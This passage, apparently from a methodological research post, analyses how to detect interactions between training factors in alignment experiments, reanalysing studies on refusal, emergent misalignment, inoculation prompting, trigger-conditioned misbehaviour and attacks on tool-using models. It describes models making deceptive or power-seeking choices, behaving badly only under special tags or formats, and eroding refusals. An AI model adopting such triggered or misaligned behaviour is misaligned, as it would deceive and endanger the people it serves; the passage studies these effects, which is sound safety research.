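| Refused with neither factor | Either factor is enough | Refused only with both | Never refused | Contrast in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.3% | 36.7% | 55.0% | +29.3 |
| 10% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 0 |
| 50% | 40.0% | 8.8% | 1.2% | −31.2 |

In the middle row, the model refuses 40% of the prompts only when both factors are present, but the contrast is zero in both percentage points and log-odds. Prompts for which either factor alone is enough exactly offset that 40% in the contrast. A contrast of zero is therefore not evidence that the factors work separately on each prompt.

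A sufficient-cause interaction also doesn't establish how the two factors work together. Two people may be able to push a car that neither could move alone, even though their forces only add. Similarly, a researcher who finds that 28% of prompts need both factors can't conclude that safety text teaches the model something that preference training then relies on, because two factors that each push the model toward refusal without affecting each other could produce the same result.

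### What can be tested near a ceiling

No refusal rate can exceed 100%, so if p₁₀ + p₀₁ is 100% or more, the bound p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ cannot be positive, however many prompts need both factors. With refusal rates of 50%, 90%, 90% and 98.8%, the bound is −81%. Assuming that neither factor ever does harm raises the limit on p₁₀ + p₀₁ to 100% + p₀₀, but here that limit is 150% and p₁₀ + p₀₁ is 180%. Neither version of the test could detect the 8.8% of prompts in the last row of the table that the model refuses only with both factors. As VanderWeele and Robins (2006) point out in *Biologic Interaction and Their Identification*, their conditions are sufficient but not necessary for an interaction, so a failed test doesn't show that there is none.

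Applying the same argument to failures gives a test for redundancy. Write f for the failure rate, 1 − p. Start with the prompts that the model with neither factor answers, f₀₀. Remove those that the model with only the first factor still answers, at most f₁₀, and those that the model with only the second factor still answers, at most f₀₁. Either factor alone is enough to make the model refuse the rest, so

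share for which either factor alone is enough ≥ f₀₀ − f₁₀ − f₀₁

The model fails on 50% of prompts with neither factor, 10% with each factor alone and 1.2% with both, so at least 30% of prompts are ones it fails with neither factor but refuses with either one alone. If adding a factor never makes the model fail on a prompt it would otherwise refuse, it also refuses these prompts with both factors, so it fails on them only when both are absent. The bound then rises to 31.2%, which is the interaction contrast with its sign reversed.

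The two tests can never both succeed on the same four rates, because finding prompts that need both factors requires p₁₀ + p₀₁ to be below 100%, and finding redundancy requires the sum to be above 100%. The difficulty of the prompts therefore determines which result an experiment can produce. If the sum is exactly 100%, as in the middle row of the table, neither test can succeed.

The earlier example, in which each factor multiplies the odds of refusal by 1,000, shows both results. Either factor alone is enough to produce refusal on at least 49.8% of plain prompts, while both are needed on at least 49.8% of the hardest prompts. These patterns are misleading about latent effects, but they correctly describe which prompts the models refuse.

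If an experimenter mixed equal numbers of plain and hardest prompts, the refusal rates would be about 25%, 50%, 50% and 75%, so the contrast would be zero and both tests would fail. Testing each kind of prompt separately shows that either factor is enough for at least 24.9% of the whole set and that at least another 24.9% needs both. Separate testing is valid because VanderWeele and Richardson's result applies within any group that shares the same measured characteristics. The experimenter should define the groups before looking at the results, because with enough groups one of them will probably pass by chance.

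### Counting the patterns prompt by prompt

VanderWeele and Richardson explain that medical researchers rely on bounds because they can observe only one of the possible outcomes for each person. Nobody can see whether a smoker with lung cancer would have stayed healthy as a non-smoker. An alignment researcher, by contrast, can give the same prompts to all four models and count how many produce each pattern of results.

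Two experiments with identical refusal rates can differ completely in these counts.

| Pattern | Common threshold | Separate specialities |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 10% | 10% |
| First factor is enough, second is not | 0% | 40% |
| Second factor is enough, first is not | 0% | 40% |
| Either factor is enough | 40% | 0% |
| Refuses only with both | 40% | 0% |
| Never refuses | 10% | 10% |

Both columns give rates of 10%, 50%, 50% and 90%. The left column comes from the threshold model. In the right column, each factor works on a different kind of prompt. Safety text might help the model recognise dangerous chemistry, while preference training helps it resist emotional appeals. Removing either factor lowers the rate by 40 points in both columns. But in the left column, the two factors push the same prompts toward the same threshold, so a developer who drops safety text has a better chance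 of making up the loss with more preference training.

Counting patterns also tests the assumption that neither factor ever does harm. There are 16 possible patterns, and in each of the ten missing from the table, adding a factor makes a model stop refusing in at least one case. If many prompts show those patterns even after repeated testing, the researcher should use the bounds that don't need the assumption.

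Even a complete count would not identify every pie. According to *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy*, two factors give nine classes of pie, and four rates are too few to determine them all. Response patterns contain more information than the rates, but *Unraveling Causality* notes that the same pattern can correspond to different sets of sufficient causes.

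### Answers that vary by chance

So far, we have assumed that each model always responds to a given prompt in the same way. The corresponding assumption in medicine is that the two factors and the context, some of it perhaps unobserved, completely determine the outcome. Berzuini and Dawid (2010) call this "deep determinism" in *Deep determinism and the assessment of mechanistic interaction*. But language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time.

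This randomness can create every pattern in the table. Suppose neither factor has any effect and all four models refuse each prompt with 50% probability. With one reply per model, the 16 patterns are equally likely, so about 62 of 1,000 prompts will appear to need both factors. More prompts won't reduce that share. The bound based on rates avoids this error, since 50 − 50 − 50 is well below zero.

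Results for individual prompts can mislead even when both factors have real effects. Suppose every prompt has a refusal probability of 10% with neither factor, 50% with either factor alone and 90% with both. With one independent reply per condition, about 20% of prompts will show refusal only when both factors are present. The same share will suggest that either factor is enough. One warning sign is that 14.5% of prompts will show a pattern in which adding a factor appears to reduce refusal.

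VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *Stochastic Counterfactuals and Stochastic Sufficient Causes*, extended the theory to outcomes that vary by chance for the same individual and showed that the conditions on the rates are still enough to establish an interaction. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) explains that VanderWeele and Robins attach to each sufficient cause a random term that determines whether the cause is really sufficient on a given occasion.

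The bound then applies to occasions instead of prompts. If every prompt has refusal probabilities of 1%, 8.3%, 8.3% and 45%, no group of prompts is always refused with both factors and always answered with only one. The 28% figure means that on at least 28% of occasions, the model would refuse with both factors but answer with either one alone. This is hard to check directly because nobody can replay an occasion with a different model.

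It is easier to check whether any individual prompt has refusal probabilities with p₁₁ greater than p₁₀ + p₀₁. If the inequality holds for the averages across prompts, it must hold for at least one prompt. An experimenter can estimate the probabilities by collecting many replies to each prompt from each model, then compute p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ for each prompt, replace negative values with zero, and average the results. With overall refusal rates of 10%, 50%, 50% and 90%, this average is 40% if the prompts follow the threshold model and zero if all prompts have the same probabilities.

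Sampling error inflates this average because replacing negative values with zero keeps only the upward errors. When all prompts have the same probabilities, the expected result is 22.5% with one reply per model and still about 3% with 20. The experimenter can remove the bias by using half of the replies to select the prompts that seem to need both factors and the other half to compute the bound for those prompts.

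Rates can reveal more if researchers make assumptions about the random terms. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* discusses the assumption that these terms are independent for a given individual. If all prompts are also alike and no pie contains both factors, the factors' effects add on the log failure scale. A model that fails 50% of the time with neither factor and 10% with either one alone should then fail 2% of the time with both, as in the earlier example. A measured rate of 1.2% would be evidence of a pie containing both, even though the bound detects nothing this close to the ceiling. But this extra sensitivity comes from assuming a scale, and that assumption could easily be wrong if prompts differ.

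### Training runs that vary by chance

Developers can remove the randomness in a model's replies by always selecting the most likely next token, but training still involves randomness. A random seed determines choices such as the order of the training data, so two models trained with the same recipe but different seeds may refuse different prompts.

Suppose the factors have no effect and 20% of prompts are borderline. For each borderline prompt, each training run has a 50% chance of producing a model that always refuses it and a 50% chance of producing one that always answers it. With one model per cell, 1.25% of all prompts would be expected to appear to need both factors. Repeated sampling would seem to confirm the pattern, because each model keeps giving the same kind of reply. Training a second set of four models would expose most of these accidents. Only one in 16 of the affected prompts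 would be expected to show the pattern again, or about 0.08% of all prompts.

Differences between runs also make the bound based on rates less certain. Suppose the refusal rate varies between runs of the same recipe with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one run per cell, this contributes a standard error of 3 × √3, or 5.2 points, to p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁. Sampling 400 prompts contributes about 3.2 points, which brings the combined standard error to 6.1. In the example with a bound of 28%, the experimenter could say with 95% confidence that at least 18% of cases need both factors, where a case is a prompt together with a set of training runs. An estimated bound of 5% would be less than one standard error above zero.

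The number of runs an experiment needs depends on how much the results vary from run to run. An experimenter with only one run per cell can't estimate that variation.

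## Do published alignment experiments show interactions that survive rescaling?

One published experiment gives fairly good evidence of an interaction that no change of scale can remove. Adding safety text at the end of pretraining slightly lowered the model's refusal rate when measured before preference training, but raised it when measured afterwards. Other experiments leave out one of the four combinations of the two factors, have rates too close to 0% or 100%, or show a reversal that a single unusual training run could explain.

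The researchers published rates and differences between rates, so every interaction contrast, log-odds value and bound given for their experiments is a recalculation, as are the table entries marked "recalculated".

### A deficit that becomes an advantage

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, asked whether the last text in pretraining affects how a model responds to later training. They started from a partly trained version of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and made six branches. They trained each branch on a different source for 500 million tokens, about 1% of what the model had already seen. The web branch got educational web pages. The safety branch got harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers.

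All six branches then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and the same DPO, which rewarded helpfulness. The team measured refusal on three sets of harmful prompts (AdvBench, BeaverTails and XSTest-unsafe) and averaged the rates. After they removed prompts that overlapped with the safety text, DPO lowered refusal by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 points in the safety branch. They repeated the comparison with Pythia-1B, a model from another family.

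| Model and final text | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, web | 89.5% | 57.3% (recalculated) |
| OLMo, safety | 88.2% | 64.2% (recalculated) |
| Pythia, web | 84.3% | 59.0% |
| Pythia, safety | 79.6% | 69.1% |

In both models, the safety branch refused less than the web branch before DPO and more after it. The interaction contrast is +8.2 points for OLMo and +14.8 for Pythia, or +0.42 and +0.76 in log-odds. Because the effect of the safety text changes direction, no order-preserving change of scale can make these rates additive.

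For OLMo, the first half of the reversal is less certain than the second. The difference between the branches after SFT had a p-value of 0.069 across three seeds, compared with 0.002 after DPO. If the branches were really tied after SFT, the interaction would still be nonremovable. If the safety branch was really slightly ahead, some change of scale could remove the interaction, but switching to log-odds probably would not. DPO would have had the same effect on both branches in log-odds only if the safety branch had refused about 91.9% of prompts after SFT instead of 88.2%.

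The three seeds varied SFT, DPO and evaluation, but each branch had only one run of the final pretraining stage, so chance variation in that stage could explain the reversal. The Pythia result makes this less likely, because a new pair of runs gave a larger reversal in the same direction.

The protection also appeared when the team replaced DPO with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch, although both reached about 59% accuracy on the task. With a second arithmetic task, refusal fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points, respectively.

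These results don't show whether a model needs both safety text and refusal training, because every branch had refusal examples in SFT. The second factor is later training that erodes refusal as a side effect, and the safety text reduces that erosion.

### Could a ceiling have hidden a difference?

The matching refusal rates after SFT would mean much less if both branches had been refusing almost everything. The safety text might then have strengthened the latent propensity to refuse without changing the measured rate, and DPO would only have lowered both rates enough to reveal the difference.

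Each branch's average refusal rate was below 90%, so every branch was below the ceiling on at least one of the three prompt sets. But an average of 89.5% could come from 100% on AdvBench, 99% on XSTest and about 70% on BeaverTails. Lu and colleagues plot the separate rates but print only the averages, so readers can't check exactly how close each branch was to the ceiling on each prompt set.

They do state that the web branch was at least as high as the safety branch on every set after SFT. The average gap was 1.3 points, so the three gaps add up to about 3.9, and no single gap can be larger than that because none is negative. During DPO, the safety branch lost 16.2 fewer points than the web branch on XSTest, 5.2 fewer on BeaverTails and 3.3 fewer on AdvBench. It must therefore have finished ahead by at least 12 points on XSTest and about 1 point on BeaverTails, but it could have finished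 slightly behind on AdvBench.

XSTest accounts for two thirds of the average protection, so a ceiling there would matter most. The next table shows how much higher the safety branch would have had to score if DPO had the same effect on both branches in log-odds, assuming both refused the same share of XSTest's 200 prompts after SFT.

| Refusal on XSTest after SFT | Rate the safety branch would have needed (recalculated) | Extra refusals in 200 prompts |
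|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.1% | 18 |
| 90% | 94.6% | 9 |
| 95% | 97.3% | 5 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 1 |

If both branches refused about 90% of these prompts, the team would probably have noticed nine extra refusals. If they refused about 99%, the whole advantage could have been a single extra refusal, which the team could have missed. A ceiling effect could therefore still explain the XSTest result.

A ceiling is a less convincing explanation for Pythia. A ceiling can shrink a difference but can't reverse it, and Pythia's safety branch was 4.7 points behind after SFT, mainly because of BeaverTails. That branch then lost 21.1 fewer points on BeaverTails than the web branch did.

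### What the protection depends on

The team trained two further branches on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. With the safety text last, DPO lowered refusal by an average of 20.9 points across the three prompt sets (recalculated). With the safety text first, it lowered refusal by 35.9 points, so the protection had disappeared. An experimenter who recorded only whether a model was trained on safety text would put both branches in the same cell and miss this difference.

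The content of the text also mattered. Text about norms and AI governance contained more refusal phrases than the safety text but gave no consistent protection. Synthetic educational text contained no special safety material, yet the branch trained on it did not differ significantly from the safety branch after DPO (p = 0.59). The educational text gave strong protection on XSTest and weak protection on AdvBench. The protection may therefore come from something broader than safety content.

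The same 500 million tokens gave less protection when the team added them later in pretraining. Protection fell from 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens to 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The 3.0-point figure is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds.

Part of this decline could be a ceiling effect. After DPO, the web branch with 4 trillion tokens still refused 99.7% of AdvBench prompts and an average of 85.1% across the three sets (recalculated). DPO can have lowered that average by at most 15 points, so there was much less loss for the safety text to prevent. But scores on the other two sets had plenty of room to rise, and there the safety branch finished slightly behind the web branch. In a cleaner test, the team kept the 49-billion-token starting point and reduced the amount of safety text. Fifty million tokens still gave clear protection,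 and five million gave almost none.

In OLMo, the safety branch also refused more benign requests. In a check on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of safe or borderline prompts, its refusal rate fell by 13.5 points less than the web branch's, about the same as the 13.2-point difference on XSTest in that check. Scores from a separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' replies were. The interaction in OLMo therefore concerns the tendency to refuse, and may not extend to the harm gap, the difference between refusal of harmful and benign prompts. In Pythia, however, both branches refused about 38% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, so the safety branch refused more harmful requests without refusing more of these prompts.

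### Misalignment text that appears to help

Tice and colleagues found a reversal in larger, 6.9-billion-parameter models. They tested documents about AI systems behaving well and documents about AI systems behaving badly, adding each kind throughout pretraining, only during midtraining, or only in a short final stage. The documents covered the scenarios in the main questions but not those in a held-out set.

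Each question offered two actions, and the table gives the share of misaligned choices before and after post-training. The rates after post-training come from prompts with no system message about the AI's character.

| Added documents | Main questions, before | Main questions, after | Held-out, before | Held-out, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% | 39.6% | 29.2% |
| Misalignment, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 40.1% | 19.0% |
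| Misalignment, midtraining | 67.2% | 44.6% | 59.8% | 37.9% |
| Misalignment, final stage | 73.5% | 45.7% | 67.9% | 39.0% |
| Alignment, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| Alignment, final stage | 0.9% | 15.2% | 0.6% | 12.6% |

Before post-training, adding misalignment text throughout pretraining raised the rate of misaligned choices on the main questions by 6.1 points. After post-training, the model trained on that text chose the misaligned action 8.0 points less often than the baseline, so the interaction contrast is −14.1 points. None of the four rates is near 0% or 100%, so if the reversal is real, neither a ceiling nor the choice of scale can explain it.

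The second half of the reversal is consistent across tests. The model trained on misalignment text did better after post-training under all four system-prompt conditions, by 8 to 16 points on the main questions and 10 to 21 points on the held-out ones.

The evidence for the first half is weaker. On the held-out questions, the two models were almost tied before post-training, at 39.6% and 40.1%. The 6.1-point increase on the main questions is about 2.7 standard errors if we treat the two rates as independent. But the published standard errors reflect only differences between prompt formats, and each condition had only one pretraining run. If scores varied between runs of the same recipe with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, that alone would make a 6.1-point gap non-significant.

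The reversal occurs only in the model that had its own pretraining run from the start, which is another reason for caution. The models with later additions share the baseline's pretraining run up to midtraining or beyond, so differences between pretraining runs can't explain their results. In those models, misalignment text increased misaligned choices both before and after post-training.

That model's rate of misaligned choices fell substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the proportion of misalignment documents had not changed. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. This is plausible, but the models with later additions also saw only about a tenth as many misalignment tokens. The models differ in timing, amount and pretraining run, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the reversal.

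### Post-training in opposite directions

The alignment documents produce a different reversal, in the effect of post-training. Post-training lowered misaligned choices on the main questions from 44.7% to 34.9% in the baseline, but raised them from 9.2% to 13.2% in the model with alignment text throughout. With no system message, post-training raised the rate in all six models trained with alignment text, including three whose other pretraining data had most discussion of AI filtered out. These models came from several pretraining runs, so one unusual run is unlikely to explain the increase.

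Tice and colleagues attribute the increase to a mismatch between their post-training data and the test questions. The safety examples, a small part of that data, mostly covered misuse, such as requests for dangerous information or toxic content. The test questions covered deception, power-seeking and similar behaviour by the AI itself.

The answer format is another possible cause. The team used different prompts before and after post-training, so a change in the rate combines the effects of training and format. If the new format made a model guess on some questions, half of those guesses would be misaligned, which would create a floor just as a judge's errors would. The model that started at 0.9% would score 15.2% if it guessed on 29% of questions and otherwise behaved as before.

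If the baseline guessed at the same rate, its 34.9% would correspond to 28.7% on the questions where it did not guess. Post-training would then have improved the baseline, while the other model would have had almost no room to improve. Guessing at the same rate can't explain the reversal with misalignment text, because it would not change which of two models scores higher.

On either account, alignment text and post-training look more like substitutes than factors that work only together. Each lowers misaligned choices on its own, and post-training adds no measurable benefit for a model already trained on the alignment text.

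### Averages that hide the answer

Halloran (2025), in *MCP Safety Training*, tested two defences against attacks on models that use software tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to files and services. The attacks were casual requests without obviously harmful words. The first defence was DPO on examples of refusing such requests. The second retrieved similar attacks and harmless requests from the same training data and added them to the prompt. The same four-cell calculation applies, even though retrieval is not training.

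Halloran sampled ten replies to each attack and counted a "strict refusal" only if the model refused all ten times. The average strict refusal rate was 6.7% with DPO, 12.2% with retrieved examples and 24.1% with both. The combined rate is higher than the other two added together, which might suggest that the defences reinforce each other. But the three rates have odds of 0.072, 0.139 and 0.318, so their effects would add exactly in log-odds if

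odds with neither = 0.072 × 0.139 / 0.318 = 0.031

This is an untreated refusal rate of 3.0%.

Halloran gives the untreated average as 8.5%, which makes the interaction contrast +13.7 points, or +1.08 in log-odds. DPO would then lower strict refusal from 8.5% to 6.7% on its own but raise it from 12.2% to 24.1% alongside retrieval. Taken at face value, this reversal would make the interaction nonremovable.

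However, the averages don't fit the paper's other results. Halloran reports that DPO improved most of the eight models. A plain average of 6.7% is also impossible, because with DPO, Llama-3.1-8B strictly refused 34% of attacks and Llama-3.2-1B strictly refused 23.9%. Even if the other six models had refused nothing, the average would have been 7.2%.

Llama-3.1-8B also has a large influence on the averages. It strictly refused 73.4% of attacks with retrieved examples, which alone would contribute 9.2 points to an average of 12.2% over eight models. Halloran reports all four cells for this model.

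| Llama-3.1-8B | No retrieved examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 23.8% | 73.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 79.8% |

DPO and retrieved examples each help with or without the other, so a change of scale can remove any interaction between them. The interaction contrast is −3.8 percentage points, −0.14 in log-odds, and +0.13 on the negative log of the failure rate. DPO multiplies the odds of strict refusal by 1.65 without retrieved examples and by 1.43 with them. With 115 test attacks, the standard error of the log-odds contrast is about 0.43, so the data are compatible with additivity and with a moderate interaction in either direction.

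### Inoculation and the missing cells

Several experiments from 2026 start from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely. Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent this by adding an instruction to the training prompts that requests or permits the bad behaviour. The model should then be less likely to behave the same way when the instruction is absent.

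Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether inoculation works better with on-policy data, meaning answers written by the model being trained. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly under a prompt that asked for wrong answers, then tested it on unrelated questions with the same prompt. It gave misaligned replies 11.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers and 21.6% when another model had written them.

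Both versions had inoculation, so the main comparison covers only two of the four cells. It suggests that the source of the answers matters for inoculated models. To learn whether inoculation and on-policy data reinforce each other, the team would also need to compare the two kinds of data without inoculation.

Another of their experiments has enough cells to test for joint dependence, although its second factor is a test prompt. The team trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions, and 25.0% of the time when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. GPT-4o without the extra training gave no misaligned answers with that prompt. The sufficient-cause bound is therefore at least 25.0 − 0.4 − 0, or 24.6%.

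In about a quarter of cases, the misaligned answer required both the insecure-code training and the prompt, but the two effects could still be additive in log-odds.

The team's clearest reversal also involves a test prompt. They trained GPT-4.1 on ordinary data mixed with a small set of distinctively formatted answers that matched Hitler's biography. When asked its name in that format, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of replies without inoculation and almost never with it. But when the test included the inoculation prompt, the inoculated model did so nearly 100% of the time. Inoculation therefore lowers the rate without the prompt and raises it with the prompt, unless the prompt also takes the uninoculated model to nearly 100%. Dubiński and colleagues tested uninoculated models with the same set of prompts and found no systematic pattern. They excluded one of ten training runs,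 in which inoculation had failed.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) combined inoculation with midtraining on documents about AI systems that behave badly only when a newly invented tag is present. They then trained the model to give risky advice with the tag in its prompt, and tested it without the tag. It gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained with the tag but without the midtraining. That second model did no better than one with neither the tag nor the midtraining.

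This gives three of the four cells. The missing one is a model with the special midtraining that learns from the risky advice without the tag. If it also gave risky advice 21% of the time, the documents would be enough without the tag, whereas a rate of 49% would mean both are needed. The published rates don't rule out either result. Documents with harmless themes, such as an AI that relates everything to baking when the tag is present, also reduced risky advice, by about 9 points on average, so some of the benefit doesn't depend on documents about unsafe behaviour.

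### Midtraining followed by conflicting data

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, ran all four combinations in an invented setting where a model assigns crews to trading runs. The midtraining documents described dispatchers who either follow a charter based on fairness or maximise profit, while control models saw unrelated text. The team then fine-tuned the models either on examples where both motives led to the same choice, or on the same set with 2% replaced by examples that favoured one motive.

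When all the examples were ambiguous, the charter model chose the charter's crew 90% of the time, and the profit model chose the more profitable crew 92% of the time. When 2% of the examples favoured profit, the charter model chose the charter's crew 13% of the time. Baines and colleagues describe this as erasing the effect of midtraining.

With ambiguous examples, the charter model chose the charter's crew at least 82 percentage points more often than the profit model. After the conflicting examples, its lead was at most 13 points. In log-odds, however, the original difference of at least 4.64 would persist if the profit model then chose the charter's crew 0.14% of the time. The experimenters would need more than 2,000 test cases to distinguish that rate from zero with reasonable confidence. Whether midtraining still affects a latent propensity therefore depends on small differences near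 the floor.

Another comparison in the same paper avoids this problem. Charter midtraining raised the rate of charter choices by 34 points over the control when the team used supervised training on the ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points when they used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. After that reinforcement learning, all the models chose profit slightly more than half the time.

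A gap of 34 percentage points is at least 1.42 in log-odds wherever it lies on the scale, while a gap of 8 points near the middle is only about 0.32, so the interaction is present in log-odds as well as percentage points. Because midtraining helped in both cases, the interaction could still disappear on some other scale. The charter model was also midtrained on 190 million tokens and the control on only 50 million, which makes the size of each effect harder to interpret.

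The team also tested what happens when fine-tuning demonstrates only some of the charter's rules. Both the charter and control models followed the demonstrated rules almost perfectly. For two rules that fine-tuning left out, midtraining raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model. Midtraining and demonstrations look redundant here because midtraining helped only where demonstrations were absent, but this could be a ceiling effect, since compliance with the demonstrated rules had almost no room to improve. The demonstrated and omitted rules may also differ in difficulty, which could contribute to the pattern.

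Most cells in these experiments had only one training run, and results from O'Brien and colleagues show that outcomes can vary between runs. In reinforcement learning that rewarded risky advice, their most varied set of midtraining documents kept misalignment near the floor in every run. With each of the other document sets, and with ordinary inoculation prompting, misalignment spread beyond the training prompt in at least one run. An experimenter who ran one of these other methods only once could have concluded either that it worked or that it failed.

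## Which alignment metrics leave room to see an interaction?

In the OLMo experiment, refusal on XSTest may have been close enough to 100% to hide a difference between the branches. A different metric might have shown whether there was one. Scores need room to rise or fall in all four cells to reveal an interaction. The metric should also track one trait, because the argument about removable interactions depends on a single latent propensity behind the rate. Each scoring method can also add artefacts, some of which look exactly like an interaction.

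### Binary refusal

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited HELM Safety, a public leaderboard hosted by Stanford University. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Across 81 models, the average pass rates were between 92% and 94% on three of them and 67% on the fourth, HarmBench. Only HarmBench left enough variation to study individual prompts.

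The team then used item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, to test whether one trait could explain the HarmBench results. In the simplest version, each AI model has one ability, each prompt has one difficulty, and the log-odds of a pass equal the ability minus the difficulty. A two-parameter version also lets prompts differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. The three-trait version gives each AI model separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

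The team fitted each version to 80% of the results and used it to predict the rest. Log-loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the version gave to the actual result, so lower is better. The last column converts log-loss back to a typical probability.

| Version | Held-out log-loss | Typical probability of the actual result (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|
| One trait, two parameters per prompt | 0.470 | 63% |
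| One trait, difficulty only | 0.330 | 72% |
| One trait, three parameters per prompt | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three traits, two parameters per prompt | 0.258 | 77% |

Comparing the first and last rows overstates the case for three traits. The two-parameter version includes the difficulty-only version as a special case, so it should fit the training data at least as well. Judging by the published fit statistics, it fit much worse, probably because the software failed to find a good solution. Comparing 0.322 with 0.258 is fairer, and three traits still predicted better in all five random splits of the data.

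Copyright prompts account for much of the difference. A model may fail to recite a protected text because it never memorised it, which is scored the same as a refusal. The abilities for direct and embedded requests correlated at 0.785, while the copyright ability correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. When the team dropped the copyright prompts, two traits did better than one by just 0.015. Direct and embedded requests therefore measure nearly the same trait, at least across these models, though a particular training factor could still affect them differently.

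### Why a blend of traits has no single scale

Suppose that half the prompts in a test depend on one trait, x, and half on another, y. Instead of p = f(x), the measured rate is then

p = ½f(x) + ½g(y)

Many combinations of x and y give the same p, so no transformation of p can recover either trait. The scale on which two factors' effects add also depends on which traits they change. If one factor raises only x and the other only y, their effects add in percentage points. If both raise only x, their effects may add in the log-odds for the first half of the prompts, in which case they usually won't add in percentage points.

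A blended metric can produce a reversal when neither trait has an interaction. Suppose half the prompts ask for dangerous help and half ask for copyrighted text. Preference training multiplies the odds of passing by 9 on the dangerous requests and doesn't change them on the copyright requests. The safety text, which comes from published books, also multiplies the odds by 9 on the dangerous requests, but it makes the model memorise more protected text, which divides the odds by 3 on the copyright requests.

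| Prompts | Neither | Safety text | Preference training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 50% | 90% | 90% | 98.8% |
| Copyrighted text | 75% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Average | 62.5% | 70.0% | 82.5% | 74.4% |

In each of the first two rows, the factors' effects add exactly in log-odds. When the two rows are averaged, safety text raises the pass rate by 7.5 points on its own but lowers it by 8.1 points after preference training. No increasing transformation of the average can remove this interaction, even though it comes only from the averaging. A reversal like this is therefore evidence about a latent trait only if the score tracks that trait.

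Real scores can mislead in a similar way. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall HarmBench ability and still found differences on 13 of 398 prompts. When they matched the models separately on each of the three kinds of request, a difference remained on only one prompt. They caution that the separate matching could also have removed real differences between the developers.

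### The harm gap

Because the harm gap subtracts benign refusals, it helps to distinguish a model that recognises harm from one that refuses almost everything.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, measured it at three stages of Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model. They used 100 harmful prompts and 100 benign prompts on matching themes, in plain and reformatted versions.

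| Refusal rate | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmful | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Plain, benign | 45% | 17% | 16% |
| Plain, harm gap | 55 points | 79 points | 80 points |
| Reformatted, harmful | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Reformatted, benign | 79% | 61% | 48% |
| Reformatted, harm gap | 20 points | 29 points | 46 points |

Between the first and last stages, refusal of reformatted harmful prompts fell from 99% to 94%. Five of the 100 prompts were no longer refused and none changed the other way (p = 0.06), so the experiment didn't resolve whether the underlying rate had changed. The harm gap rose by 26 points, with a 95% interval from 14 to 38. The whole rise came from a drop in refusal of benign prompts, which had plenty of room to fall.

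On benign prompts, training after SFT lowered refusal by 29 points for plain prompts and 31 for reformatted ones. In log-odds, the drops were 1.46 and 1.40. The effects of training and format were therefore nearly additive on both scales. The log-odds comparison can't be made on harmful prompts because the first model refused all 100 plain requests, and the log-odds of a 100% refusal rate are infinite.

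Zhang and colleagues also compared four finished models. The models' refusal rates ranged from 38% to 95% on plain harmful prompts, but from 91% to 99% on the reformatted ones. The team warns that 100 prompts cannot show whether the models really became alike (equalisation) or a ceiling hides remaining differences (saturation). Refusal rates on reformatted benign prompts still ranged from 30% to 99%.

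The difference between two bounded rates can rise on one scale and fall on another. Tülu's harm gap on reformatted prompts rose in percentage points but fell in log-odds, from 3.27 to 2.83. The log-odds fall depends on a single prompt. If the first model had answered two harmful prompts instead of one, its log-odds gap would have been 2.57, and the gap would have risen on both scales.

The harm gap also mixes a model's ability to tell harmful prompts from benign ones with its general tendency to refuse. Suppose each of two factors multiplies the odds of refusing any prompt by 9.

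| Refusal rate | Neither | Either alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 50% | 90% | 98.8% |
| Benign prompts | 1.2% | 10% | 50% |
| Harm gap | 48.8 points | 80 points | 48.8 points |

The log-odds for the two kinds of prompt differ by 4.39 in every cell, so neither factor changes how well the model distinguishes them. But each factor improves the harm gap on its own and worsens it when the other is present. The interaction contrast is −62.4 points, and no increasing transformation of the gap can remove the interaction.

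The contrast in the harm gap always equals the contrast for harmful prompts minus the contrast for benign ones. Here these are −31.2 and +31.2. Publishing both refusal rates lets readers see which one produced the interaction and whether a shift in general caution could explain it.

### Graded harmfulness scores

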